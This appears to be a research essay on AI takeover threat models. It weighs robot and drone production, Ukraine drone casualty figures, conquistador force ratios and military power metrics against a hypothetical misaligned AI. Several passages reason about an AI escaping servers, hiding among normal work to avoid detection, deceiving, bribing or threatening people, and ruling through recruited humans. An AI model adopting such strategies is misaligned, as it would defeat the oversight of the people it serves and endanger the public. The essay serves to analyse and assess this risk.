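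Much of this limit is in the software. Where a humanoid needs a remote operator, its hardware can do the job but its program can't, so an AI that could replace the operator would make existing robots more useful. Current language models can only partly do this. Anthropic found that they controlled robot arms far worse directly than through a specialised program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. When a language model supervised such a program, the pair did worse than the program alone, although the best models came close. The strongest models already helped on tasks that the program couldn't do alone.

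### Drones and casualties in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gives the best evidence of what large numbers of machines achieve in a conflict. Both armies rely on first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video, often into a target.

AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026) reports a Latvian intelligence service's estimate that drones cause 70 to 80% of deaths and injuries on both sides. In the Kyiv Independent, Oleksiy Melnyk of the Razumkov Center, a Ukrainian research institute, gives the same range for Russian casualties. Ukraine's defence minister claims more than 90%, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones hit 800,000 Russian targets since start of year* (2026).

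The minister's figure looks slightly high. *Ukrainian drones increased Russian military losses in July* (Levytska, 2026) reports his ministry's count of about 211,600 Russian troops killed or seriously wounded by drone units since January, with a peak of about 34,000 a month in March and April. Euromaidan Press puts all Russian losses in June at about 39,300, and even the peak monthly drone count is only 87% of that. All these counts come from one side of the war, and they may not cover the same kinds of injury.

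Euromaidan Press also reports that Russia launched 301,000 first-person-view drones in June and Ukraine about 50% more, or roughly 450,000. If drones caused 70 to 90% of Russia's casualties that month, Ukraine used about 13 to 16 drones for each Russian casualty. That ratio overstates the number needed to hit a soldier, because many drones were aimed at vehicles, guns and supplies.

Launches on this scale have not decided the war. The Latvian service concludes that drones make fighting more dynamic locally but reduce either side's chance of a strategic breakthrough. Both armies have similar numbers of drones, and neither can gather troops without exposing them.

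### How fast the numbers could grow

Denain and Rivière estimate that if robots suddenly became useful enough that money was no obstacle, a new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant would take six to ten months.

Gears would be the next constraint. A humanoid needs a gearbox called a reducer at each major joint to turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the basic humanoid that Denain and Rivière describe needs six, so current output allows at most 500,000 humanoids a year, assuming no other industry uses any of these reducers. That is about 30 times the 2025 total.

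They then suppose that demand jumps at the end of 2027 and estimate yearly output three years later. Making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year looks clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million looks plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. For drones, 100 to 200 million a year looks achievable. Drones need less preparation, as Ukraine showed when it went from small workshops to making more than 2 million a year.

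Prices would fall too. Todd estimates in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that a humanoid costs about $100,000 when perhaps 10,000 are made a year, and that costs fall about 20% each time production doubles. Increasing production to 10 million a year would take about ten doublings, which would bring the price to about $11,000.

These forecasts assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. Denain and Rivière exclude robots that help build robots and any speed-up from a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people. Some people who expect such an AI guess that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of its arrival, at least 100 times the plausible range for 2030. Nobody has tested that guess, but a factory line that takes months to install would slow even a very good planner. The International Federation of Robotics expects no mass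 adoption of humanoids as general helpers in the near or medium term.

### The argument that hands set the limit

Some writers on AI risk conclude that physical means, more than intelligence, limit what a misaligned AI can do. Their argument has four premises.

1. An AI can act only while it has working chips and electricity.
2. People now supply the electricity, the spare parts and the repairs.
3. Existing robots can't take over this work, and building enough that can would take years.
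4. The AI can't quickly invent something that makes supply chains unnecessary, such as microscopic machines that copy themselves.

If all four hold, an AI that killed or crippled humanity early would soon cause its own shutdown. It would have to wait for a robot workforce or keep people working. Copies that escaped from a company's servers could also do little on their own, so the company would have time to catch and restrict the copies still inside.

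The argument came up in the debate over Steven Byrnes's essay "Foom & Doom". Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a future kind of AI that might need only about one chip to match a person's thinking and could appear in a world much like today's. His critics granted this for the sake of argument but replied that the AI would still depend on human infrastructure for a year or more, because inventions that replace supply chains need real experiments.

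How much machinery an AI must control depends heavily on how much electricity it needs. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 came to about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. If one chip can run one copy of the AI, each copy needs about 26 kilowatt-hours a day, which the solar panels on a large roof can produce. An AI that needed all of OpenAI's chips would need the output of about two large nuclear reactors.

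People disagree about how long the existing power grid would last without staff. Those who think physical labour is the limiting factor expect it to collapse within days. Others reply that some nuclear and hydroelectric plants could run for weeks or months, that solar panels last for decades, and that an AI could prepare by storing energy or building its own power station beside a data centre.

Chips would probably last longer than the grid. If half of them failed every 20 years, about 5.5 million of the 31 million H100-equivalents sold by the middle of 2026 would still work after 50 years, although chips in constant use may fail sooner. An AI could also improve its software so that it needs fewer chips.

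Defenders of a quick takeover imagine one clever AI on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots, in a world without people. It could run another AI on each chip it finds and assemble more robots from scrap. Eventually it could make new chips with slow machines that draw circuits with an electron beam, which are simpler to build than the machines in modern chip factories. One sceptic estimated that AIs would need 300 to 3,000 years to rebuild. The reply was that an AI with no living opponents could wait that long.

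The two-robot story works only if robots can replace themselves. Suppose a robot lasts L years and adds b new robots a year, counting all the work that goes into materials, parts and power. The population grows if

b × L > 1

For the number of robots to grow, a robot that lasts three years must add more than a third of a robot a year. Robots would easily meet this condition if they only had to do final assembly. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 to 120,000 workers could assemble 10 million humanoids a year, or 83 to 250 each, so a robot doing a quarter of a person's daily work would still assemble at least 20. But the motors, reducers and chips come from other factories, which depend on mines, refineries and power stations. Nobody has estimated b for the whole chain, and it is zero as long as there is any essential step that robots can't do. Scavenging avoids most of the chain, so the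 condition can hold until the useful scrap runs out.

The strongest replies are that the AI would not start from nothing. Companies are already building robots for commercial reasons, and a patient AI could help them, then act once there were enough robots. It could also break into existing machines. If it hired, bribed, deceived or threatened people to act for it, it would need few machines of its own. Many who defend the hands argument accept that an AI could win slowly in these ways, but they argue that the delay gives people time to notice.

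The argument also depends on the AI wanting to survive. If a badly specified goal would be satisfied once people were dead, the AI wouldn't need anyone to repair its chips afterwards, so it would only need to control machines that do harm.

### Minds without machines

A simple model makes the idea of a physical limit more precise. Let N be the number of copies, M the number of machines they command, h the number of copies needed to run one machine, and v what one machine achieves. Then

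force = v × (the smaller of N/h and M)

The scarcer input, copies or drones, limits the result. If an AI has 10 million copies and 10,000 drones, and each drone needs one copy to fly it, the number of drones is the limit. In this example, v is one casualty for every 13 drones, the low end of the estimate for Ukraine in June.

| Copies | Drones | Copies that have a drone to fly | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
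| 1,000 | 10,000 | All | About 77 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 0.1% | About 770 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 0.01% | About 770 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 1% | About 7,700 |

If a misaligned AI has 10 million copies and 10,000 drones, ten times as many drones would multiply its physical force by ten, while ten times as many copies would add nothing. This holds even if each drone needs 100 copies to run it, because 10 million copies could then run 100,000 drones. The force is also small by the standards of a real war, since Ukraine launched 10,000 drones about every 16 hours in June.

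The 9,990,000 copies without a drone could still raise v by studying troop movements, choosing better targets and writing better guidance software. If this work halved the drones needed per casualty, 10,000 drones would cause about 1,540 casualties, the same gain as doubling the fleet. Measured by casualties, planning could improve results by at most a factor of 13, when every drone causes a casualty. Sending the drones at a more valuable target, such as the only fuel depot behind an advancing army, could achieve far more than the casualty count reflects.

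Going from 10 million copies to 100 million would probably add little, because the first 10 million would have found most of the improvements and copies of one model tend to overlook the same things. A more capable planner could matter more than any number of additional copies.

The model treats M as fixed, which suits a conflict lasting a day. Over several years, an AI could use its spare copies to earn money and buy more machines. An escaped AI with $100 million could buy about 1,000 humanoids at today's price, or around 9,000 at the lower price that follows from Todd's figures. Whether minds or machines limit the AI therefore depends partly on how long the conflict lasts.

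### A warhead, a grid controller and a warehouse robot

A count of actuators gives equal weight to a nuclear warhead, a computer that controls a power grid and a warehouse robot. The warhead can destroy a city. The grid computer can black out a region, though this might also cut off the AI's own data centre. Amazon's Proteus warehouse robot carries up to 400 kilograms across a flat floor at about 4 kilometres an hour.

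It is also unclear whether the grid computer counts as one machine. It sends commands to many circuit breakers, each of which is an actuator by the usual definition. Counting the breakers would make the computer hundreds or thousands of machines, while counting only what the AI communicates with would make it one.

Analysts can give each machine a weight, much as armies score weapons instead of counting men, but the ranking depends on what the weight measures. If it measures how many people a machine could kill, a warhead counts as much as millions of drones, and a warehouse robot counts for almost nothing. If it measures how much a machine helps to keep a data centre running, a warhead counts for nothing, a grid computer counts for a great deal, and a warehouse robot counts for something because it can carry spare parts. An AI with many warheads and no repair robots could threaten everyone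 and still depend on people for electricity.

The weights also depend on how much control the AI has over each machine. If a crew has to turn keys to launch a warhead, an AI that has broken into one computer on the base doesn't control the warhead. Distance matters too, because a short-range drone in one country adds nothing to a fight in another.

### What a count of machines can measure

Industry bodies count robots carefully, but they count what is useful to industry. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) follows the international definition of an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes", which excludes valves and drones. An outsider would also have to decide which machines an AI commands, and these could range from a few robots connected by design to every badly protected device on the Internet.

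When machines are the scarce input, doubling their number roughly doubles what a force can do, so counting machines is more useful for a short fight than counting AI copies. The doubling holds for machines of one kind doing one job. A second warehouse robot doubles the boxes moved, but a side that can already destroy every large city gains much less from twice as many warheads. The war in Ukraine also shows that doubling the damage may not decide the outcome if the opponent's machines multiply just as fast.

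The number of machines each side controls is a better common scale than headcount, since a drone counts as one whether a person or an AI steers it. Capturing a machine also changes the comparison twice, because one side gains it and the other loses it. If people have 100,000 drones and a misaligned AI has none, the AI would be outnumbered nine to one after capturing 10,000 of them. But this scale omits the eight billion people who can act without machines. A soldier with a rifle and a technician who can pull out a data centre's power cable both count as zero, although either could stop an AI that commanded thousands of machines somewhere else.

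## Translating a historical force ratio into AI terms

Each measure so far leaves something out. The easiest way to judge how much that matters is to apply every measure to one imagined AI. This AI runs 3.3 million instances at once, a tenth of the lowest figure in Epoch's 2026 estimate of how many agents the world's new chips could run. Each instance thinks ten times as fast as a human and works around the clock.

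### One AI on every scale

About 3.6 billion people are employed, a figure close to the International Labour Organization's estimates. That is about 1,100 workers for each instance.

Counting working hours gives a very different ratio. A week has 168 hours, so an instance at ten times human pace does 1,680 hours of thinking, as much as 42 people who work 40 hours each. The 3.3 million instances match about 139 million workers, and the ratio narrows to 1 to 26.

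This assumes that the AI's chips can run every copy at that speed. Ten times Epoch's human pace is about 83 tokens per second, so the whole population needs 275 million tokens per second. By Epoch's estimates, that would take 1.4% of the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 with short inputs, and 55% with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

The ratio of 1 to 26 is also based on the assumption that an hour of the AI's thinking is worth an hour of a person's. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for software work that takes a person an hour. An instance that writes 83 tokens per second produces about 300,000 tokens an hour, so at GPT-5's rate it would do 0.3 to 3 hours of human work in that time. The 3.3 million instances would then match 4 to 42 million workers, for a ratio between 1 to 87 and 1 to 870, though a model that needed fewer tokens for the same work would match more.

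The imagined AI looks much larger when compared with other AI systems. If it has a tenth of the chips in Epoch's estimate and other systems have the rest, the ratio is 1 to 9. But a tenth of the agents would need more than a tenth of the chips if they ran faster than the others. If Epoch's agents wrote 20 tokens per second, the slowest level in the Artificial Analysis test, agents that write 83 would need at least four times as much hardware each. The AI would then need about 42% of the chips, and the ratio would be 1 to 1.4.

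The AI may control no physical machines. If it captured 1,000 drones, it would have one for every 16,000 that manufacturers made in 2025.

| Measure | The AI | The other side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances against workers | 3.3 million | 3.6 billion | 1 to 1,100 |
| Hours of thinking or work in a week | 5.5 billion | 144 billion | 1 to 26 |
| Hours of finished work in a week, at GPT-5's token use | 0.17 to 1.7 billion | 144 billion | 1 to 870, up to 1 to 87 |
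| Compute, if all agents run at the same speed | 10% | 90% | 1 to 9 |
| Compute, if Epoch's agents run at 20 tokens per second | 42% | 58% | 1 to 1.4 |
| Pay, if the AI charges a hundredth of a worker's wage for the same hours | Wages of 1.4 million people | Wages of 3.6 billion people | 1 to 2,600 |
| Drones | 1,000 | 16 million | 1 to 16,000 |

The largest ratio is more than 10,000 times the smallest, for the same AI on the same day. The ratio also depends on who counts as an opponent. Most of the 3.6 billion workers would play no part in stopping an AI, and some do manual work, which isn't comparable to an instance's thinking. If only a third of human working hours were mental work, the ratio by hours would be 1 to 9. Against the roughly 10,000 people who work at the leading AI companies, the AI would have 330 instances for each person.

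### From Mexico to a data centre

Applying the conquistadors' success to AI requires roughly the following argument. Cortés was heavily outnumbered, and the ratio of forces measures the handicap that his technology and cunning overcame. A misaligned AI would face a similar ratio, so an AI with similar advantages could also win. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) doesn't put the argument this way, but readers could easily draw it from the paper's troop numbers.

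The first problem is deciding which soldiers to count. About 1,000 Spaniards took part in the final assault on Tenochtitlan, so the Aztec warriors outnumbered them between 80 and 300 to one. But if we include the native warriors on the Spanish side, the ratio was somewhere between 2.5 attackers per defender and one attacker per 3.7 defenders. Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that took the city.

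Leaving the allies out is still reasonable if winning them over was one of the Spaniards' advantages, and Kokotajlo credits much of the conquest to diplomacy. But then the ratio mostly measures how many people Cortés persuaded to join him, which depended on how much they resented Aztec rule. An AI's allies would be the people who work for it, knowingly or not, and a count of instances leaves them out. The conquistadors also claimed to represent a powerful state, which may have won them their first audiences with the emperors. Local rulers may have been reacting to that state more than to a few hundred men.

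The inference is weaker still because the Spaniards' opponents were divided. Some city-states stayed loyal to Tenochtitlan, some stayed neutral, and others joined Cortés and later deserted him. Pizarro arrived during a civil war. The Spaniards were divided too, and Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played one Spanish faction against another. He thinks the Spaniards' cunning is only part of the answer.

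His readers' most insistent objection was about disease. Matthew Barnett argued that Old World diseases were the main cause of both American conquests. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did and killed the emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war. Within a few years it had killed 60 to 90% of the population. If Barnett is right, the ratio of Spaniards to Incas before the epidemic overstates the disadvantage that the Spaniards overcame.

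Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had no help from disease, and that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had made his most important alliance and was already being taken seriously. He added that even if disease had destroyed nine tenths of the empires' strength, a handicap of 10,000 to one would still have been 1,000 to one. Barnett answered that an empire loses far more than nine tenths of its strength when nine tenths of its people die, because its chain of command collapses. If it loses 99.9%, the same handicap falls to 10 to one, and the conquest looks much less surprising.

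Kokotajlo added a caveat to his post limiting the lesson to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories, though he doesn't explain in the post what in them changed his mind. His replies on timing are fairly strong for Mexico and weaker for Peru, where the epidemic came before the conquest.

Historians also disagree about how large the Spaniards' technological advantage was. Another reader quoted a military historian who thinks it was overwhelming and came mostly from old inventions such as horses, pikes and metal axes. He thinks a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages. If he is right, the conquistadors don't show that a modest lead is enough, and an AI would need a far larger lead than Kokotajlo supposes to overcome the same ratio.

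Even with a correct historical ratio, we would not know which of the AI's ratios to compare it with. Cortés's soldiers and his enemies all slept at night and thought at about the same speed, so counting people and counting hours gave the same ratio. For the imagined AI, the two counts differ by a factor of 42.

An AI's ratio can also change in days, whereas Cortés needed two years to build his coalition. If the AI gained control of the other nine tenths of the chips, it would have 33 million instances, and its ratio by hours would go from 1:26 to 1:2.6. Its force could shrink just as quickly. If only 5% of the copies cooperated, roughly as in July 2026, the 3.3 million would fall to 165,000, or one for every 22,000 workers. If the owners of the chips cut the power, no instances would be left.

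A similar force ratio may not lead to a similar result. Barnett accepted that small groups with little military advantage can take over large regions, but he denied the further claim the argument needs, that a small advantage is often enough by itself. One of Kokotajlo's own examples supports Barnett. In the 1850s Japan faced Western powers whose technological lead Kokotajlo thinks was at least as large as the conquistadors', yet it kept its independence and modernised. The Dutch had warned the Japanese government that an American fleet was coming, and Japan's ruler stayed well away from the visitors. Kokotajlo thinks this knowledge helped, though he allows that Japan's unity may have mattered more.

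### The weaker claim about resources

Kokotajlo makes a more modest claim that doesn't rely on any exact ratio. He was answering people who held that an entity must have more power than the rest of the world combined to take it over. On their view, the entity would have to start out very powerful, like China or the United States, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. One conquest by a force with a tiny share of the world's resources is enough to refute their view, whatever made it succeed.

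The choice of unit matters little to this argument, because the imagined AI has less than half of the total in every row of the table. If a small share of resources can be enough for conquest, a minority share on any of these measures doesn't rule it out. But Kokotajlo says only that such conquests are occasionally possible, which gives no estimate of how likely one would be.

Cortés is also a doubtful counterexample, because his force did grow quickly. By the final assault, an army of 81,000 to 201,000 fought on his side, at least 160 times the number he had landed with. Although he didn't fully command his allies, he fits the description of an entity that gains power much faster than its rivals, in his case through alliances instead of production. On this reading, a misaligned AI could start small, but it would have to recruit people, take machines or gain chips fast enough to be large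 by the decisive fight.

Afonso is a better counterexample. His European force stayed small, and neither plague nor civil war helped him. He did use local allies, and he wanted ports rather than whole empires. His ships could also sail against the monsoon winds, which local ships apparently couldn't. A force that is small overall can be stronger where it fights.

### Military scores and what they miss

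Military analysts were frustrated by soldier counts long before anyone applied them to AI. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966), a RAND Corporation paper, Andrew Marshall called lists of men and weapons "an evasion of the problem". Such lists don't show whether one country's forces could deal with another's in a particular place. In 1940, for example, Germany quickly defeated French and British forces about equal to its own in numbers and equipment.

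Marshall thought a country has military power only relative to an opponent and a situation, which he called a contingency. Distance and supplies can decide the result before any fighting starts. He described maps of Asia with lines showing how far from home the United States and China could each support a given number of units over the existing roads, railways and ports. The lines met well inside the continent, contrary to a common view that China had the advantage there.

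He also doubted that military power is transitive. If A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A may still not be stronger than C. Replacing the soldier count with another single number for each side would treat strength as transitive. If strength in real conflicts isn't transitive, no such number can rank all the sides correctly.

Armies tried anyway. In the 1970s the US Army developed a scoring system known as WEI/WUV, for weapon effectiveness index and weighted unit value. Analysts rated each weapon against a standard weapon of the same type. They multiplied the rating by a weight for that type and by the number of weapons, then added the results for a whole unit:

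unit score = sum of (weight of the type × rating × number)

Analysts divided a force's score by that of an American armoured division to get the force's size in division equivalents, which they used to compare NATO with the Warsaw Pact.

The system can fail because adding up points treats every weapon as a substitute for every other. Suppose, using invented weights, that a tank is worth 60 points, an artillery gun 80 and a rifle 1, and that every rating equals 1. A unit with 300 tanks, 100 guns and 10,000 rifles scores 18,000 + 8,000 + 10,000 = 36,000. A unit with 36,000 rifles and nothing else gets the same score, although it would have little chance of stopping the tanks on open ground.

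The scores also left out terrain and how well the crews fought. Analysts at RAND later proposed adjusting them for the type of battle and for shortages of particular weapons. This made the scores more realistic, but a force no longer had a single score.

A score for AI would fail in the same way. If an instance were worth one point and a drone 1,000, ten million instances without drones would score the same as 10,000 drones with no one to fly them. Neither force could carry out a drone attack, because the scarcer input sets the limit.

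The political scientist Stephen Biddle emphasized how armies use their troops and weapons. In a 2004 book he argued that, since the First World War, surviving modern firepower has depended on skills such as dispersing, using cover, and moving in small groups while others fire to suppress the enemy. One of his cases is Operation Goodwood in July 1944, in which a British attack with a large advantage in tanks and aircraft stalled against deep German defences. In his account, numbers and technology matter much less against an army that has mastered these methods.

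For a misaligned AI, the closest equivalent is how well its copies divide work, share results and avoid drawing attention. The agents of July 2026 shared results but also repeated each other's work. Depending on how well they coordinate, two groups of 700 agents with the same model and chips could achieve very different results.

Marshall similarly complained that most calculations of his day assumed both sides would handle their forces equally well. He preferred to choose several contingencies, estimate how each would turn out, and weight the results by how likely and important each was. He found this hard as well, because it requires predicting how governments and armies will behave, and they rarely act like one rational person.

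Without such an analysis, planners tended to copy their opponents, which Marshall called a "symmetry syndrome". If an opponent bought bombers, planners wanted more bombers, even if air defences would have done more good. At a 1958 conference on preventing surprise attacks, the Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and bombers, while the Soviet delegates wanted to monitor ground troops. They wanted to count different forces because they had different ideas of how the next war would start. People who measure AI in instances and people who measure it in machines may also disagree about how a takeover would happen.

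### Troops per inhabitant

An occupying army needs a different ratio. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, counted the soldiers and police needed to keep order in a country per thousand inhabitants instead of per enemy fighter. Guerrillas can hide among the population, so the security forces have to protect and control everyone. Quinlivan quotes Richard Clutterbuck, a writer on the Malayan war, who called it "a dangerous illusion" that 10 to 12 government troops are needed for each guerrilla.

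| Case | Security forces | Inhabitants | Forces per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police in the United States, 1993 | – | – | 2.3 |
| United Nations mission in Cambodia | 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2.2 |
| Punjab, India | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | 111,000 | 5.5 million | About 20 |
| Northern Ireland | 32,000 | 1.6 million | About 20 |

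Quinlivan presents these cases as suggestive and says that having enough troops is necessary but not sufficient for success. Others treated the top of his range as a rule. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), his work on 13 historical cases led him to conclude that success required 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants. In 2003 he applied that ratio to Iraq's 25 million people and calculated a requirement of 500,000 foreign troops.

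The evidence for the ratio is mixed. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016) summarises seven large studies of past campaigns. Goode (2009) found a statistically meaningful link between troops per inhabitant and the outcome, but three other studies, including the institute's own, found none.

Counting soldiers per insurgent, which Clutterbuck had rejected, worked better in the Dupuy Institute's data. Its *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) reports that when a rebellion had broad popular support, governments lost every time they had five or fewer soldiers per insurgent. They lost half the time with six to ten, and won three quarters of the time with more than ten. These figures don't show that more troops caused the victories, since governments may send more troops to wars they expect to win. Specialists who have studied dozens of campaigns still disagree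 about what to divide troop numbers by.

At Quinlivan's highest ratio, controlling the world's eight billion people would require 160 million people or machines. The imagined AI's 3.3 million instances come to only 0.4 per 1,000 inhabitants. Converted into human working hours, however, they equal 139 million workers, or 17 per 1,000, which is close to the figure for Malaya.

That second figure is misleading in one respect, because the AI could watch people on that scale but couldn't arrest anyone or guard a bridge without robots. Each instance would be responsible for about 2,400 people. At ten times human pace, it could give each of them six minutes of human-speed attention a day, if cameras and phones supplied the material. If one robot does between 25% and 83% of a person's daily work, the AI would need 190 to 640 million robots to replace the soldiers. Manufacturers made about 16,000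 humanoids in 2025.

Recruiting people is the more practical way to hold a country. In Cambodia, about 20,000 United Nations personnel supervised 60,000 local police. Kokotajlo imagines AI systems that first advise one human faction and later use the people who obey them to put down rebellions by those who don't. An AI that ruled through an existing government would inherit its police and army, and would need few robots. But nobody could predict from a count of AI instances how many people would keep obeying once they understood that an AI was giving the orders.

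### Which measure for which stage

A takeover attempt has stages that need different things, and the same AI can be strong in one and weak in the next.

While the AI is hiding, size can hurt it. Suppose each copy has an independent chance of one in a million per week of doing something that makes people investigate. The chance that N copies get through a week unnoticed is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^N

If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being discovered, the chance that none is discovered is 99% for 10,000 copies and about 4% for 3.3 million. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the second figure is probably higher than 4%, though one discovery could then expose many copies at once. An AI that hides within its normal work might run millions of copies without arousing suspicion, as long as only a few do anything unusual. The best measure of its force at this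 stage is how much compute it can use for its own purposes without anybody noticing. The relevant measure of the human side is how many people and monitoring systems check its work.

During an open contest, the right measure of force depends on the kind of fight. In a struggle between AI systems over computer networks, speed, capability and compute share matter most. If the formula from board games applied, an AI with 10% of the compute would win 6 to 10% of such contests. In a physical fight that lasts a few hours, the machines each side already controls matter more, and extra copies of the AI soon have no machines left to steer. Over a year, compute would matter more again, because the AI could use spare copies to earn money and buy machines, or to win allies.

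To hold control, the AI needs enough people or machines to govern the population, and it has to keep electricity, food and repairs going for as long as it depends on them. Its share of productive cognition is more informative at this stage than during the contest, because people who rely on the AI for planning and administration would find it harder to organise without it.

| Stage | What to measure on the AI's side | What to compare it with |
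|---|---|---|
| Staying hidden | Compute it can use unnoticed, and its skill at avoiding detection | People and systems that check its work |
| Winning a contest over networks | Speed, capability and compute share | Defenders' AI systems and their reaction times |
| Winning a short physical fight | Machines it commands on the spot, and how well it uses them | Machines and troops that can reach the same place |
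| Holding control | People who obey it, working machines, and its share of essential mental work | Inhabitants, and how many of them resist |

Peru shows how different the stages can be. Pizarro captured the emperor in a single ambush, but holding the country took much longer. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and destroyed four columns of their reinforcements, and they did not complete the conquest until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.
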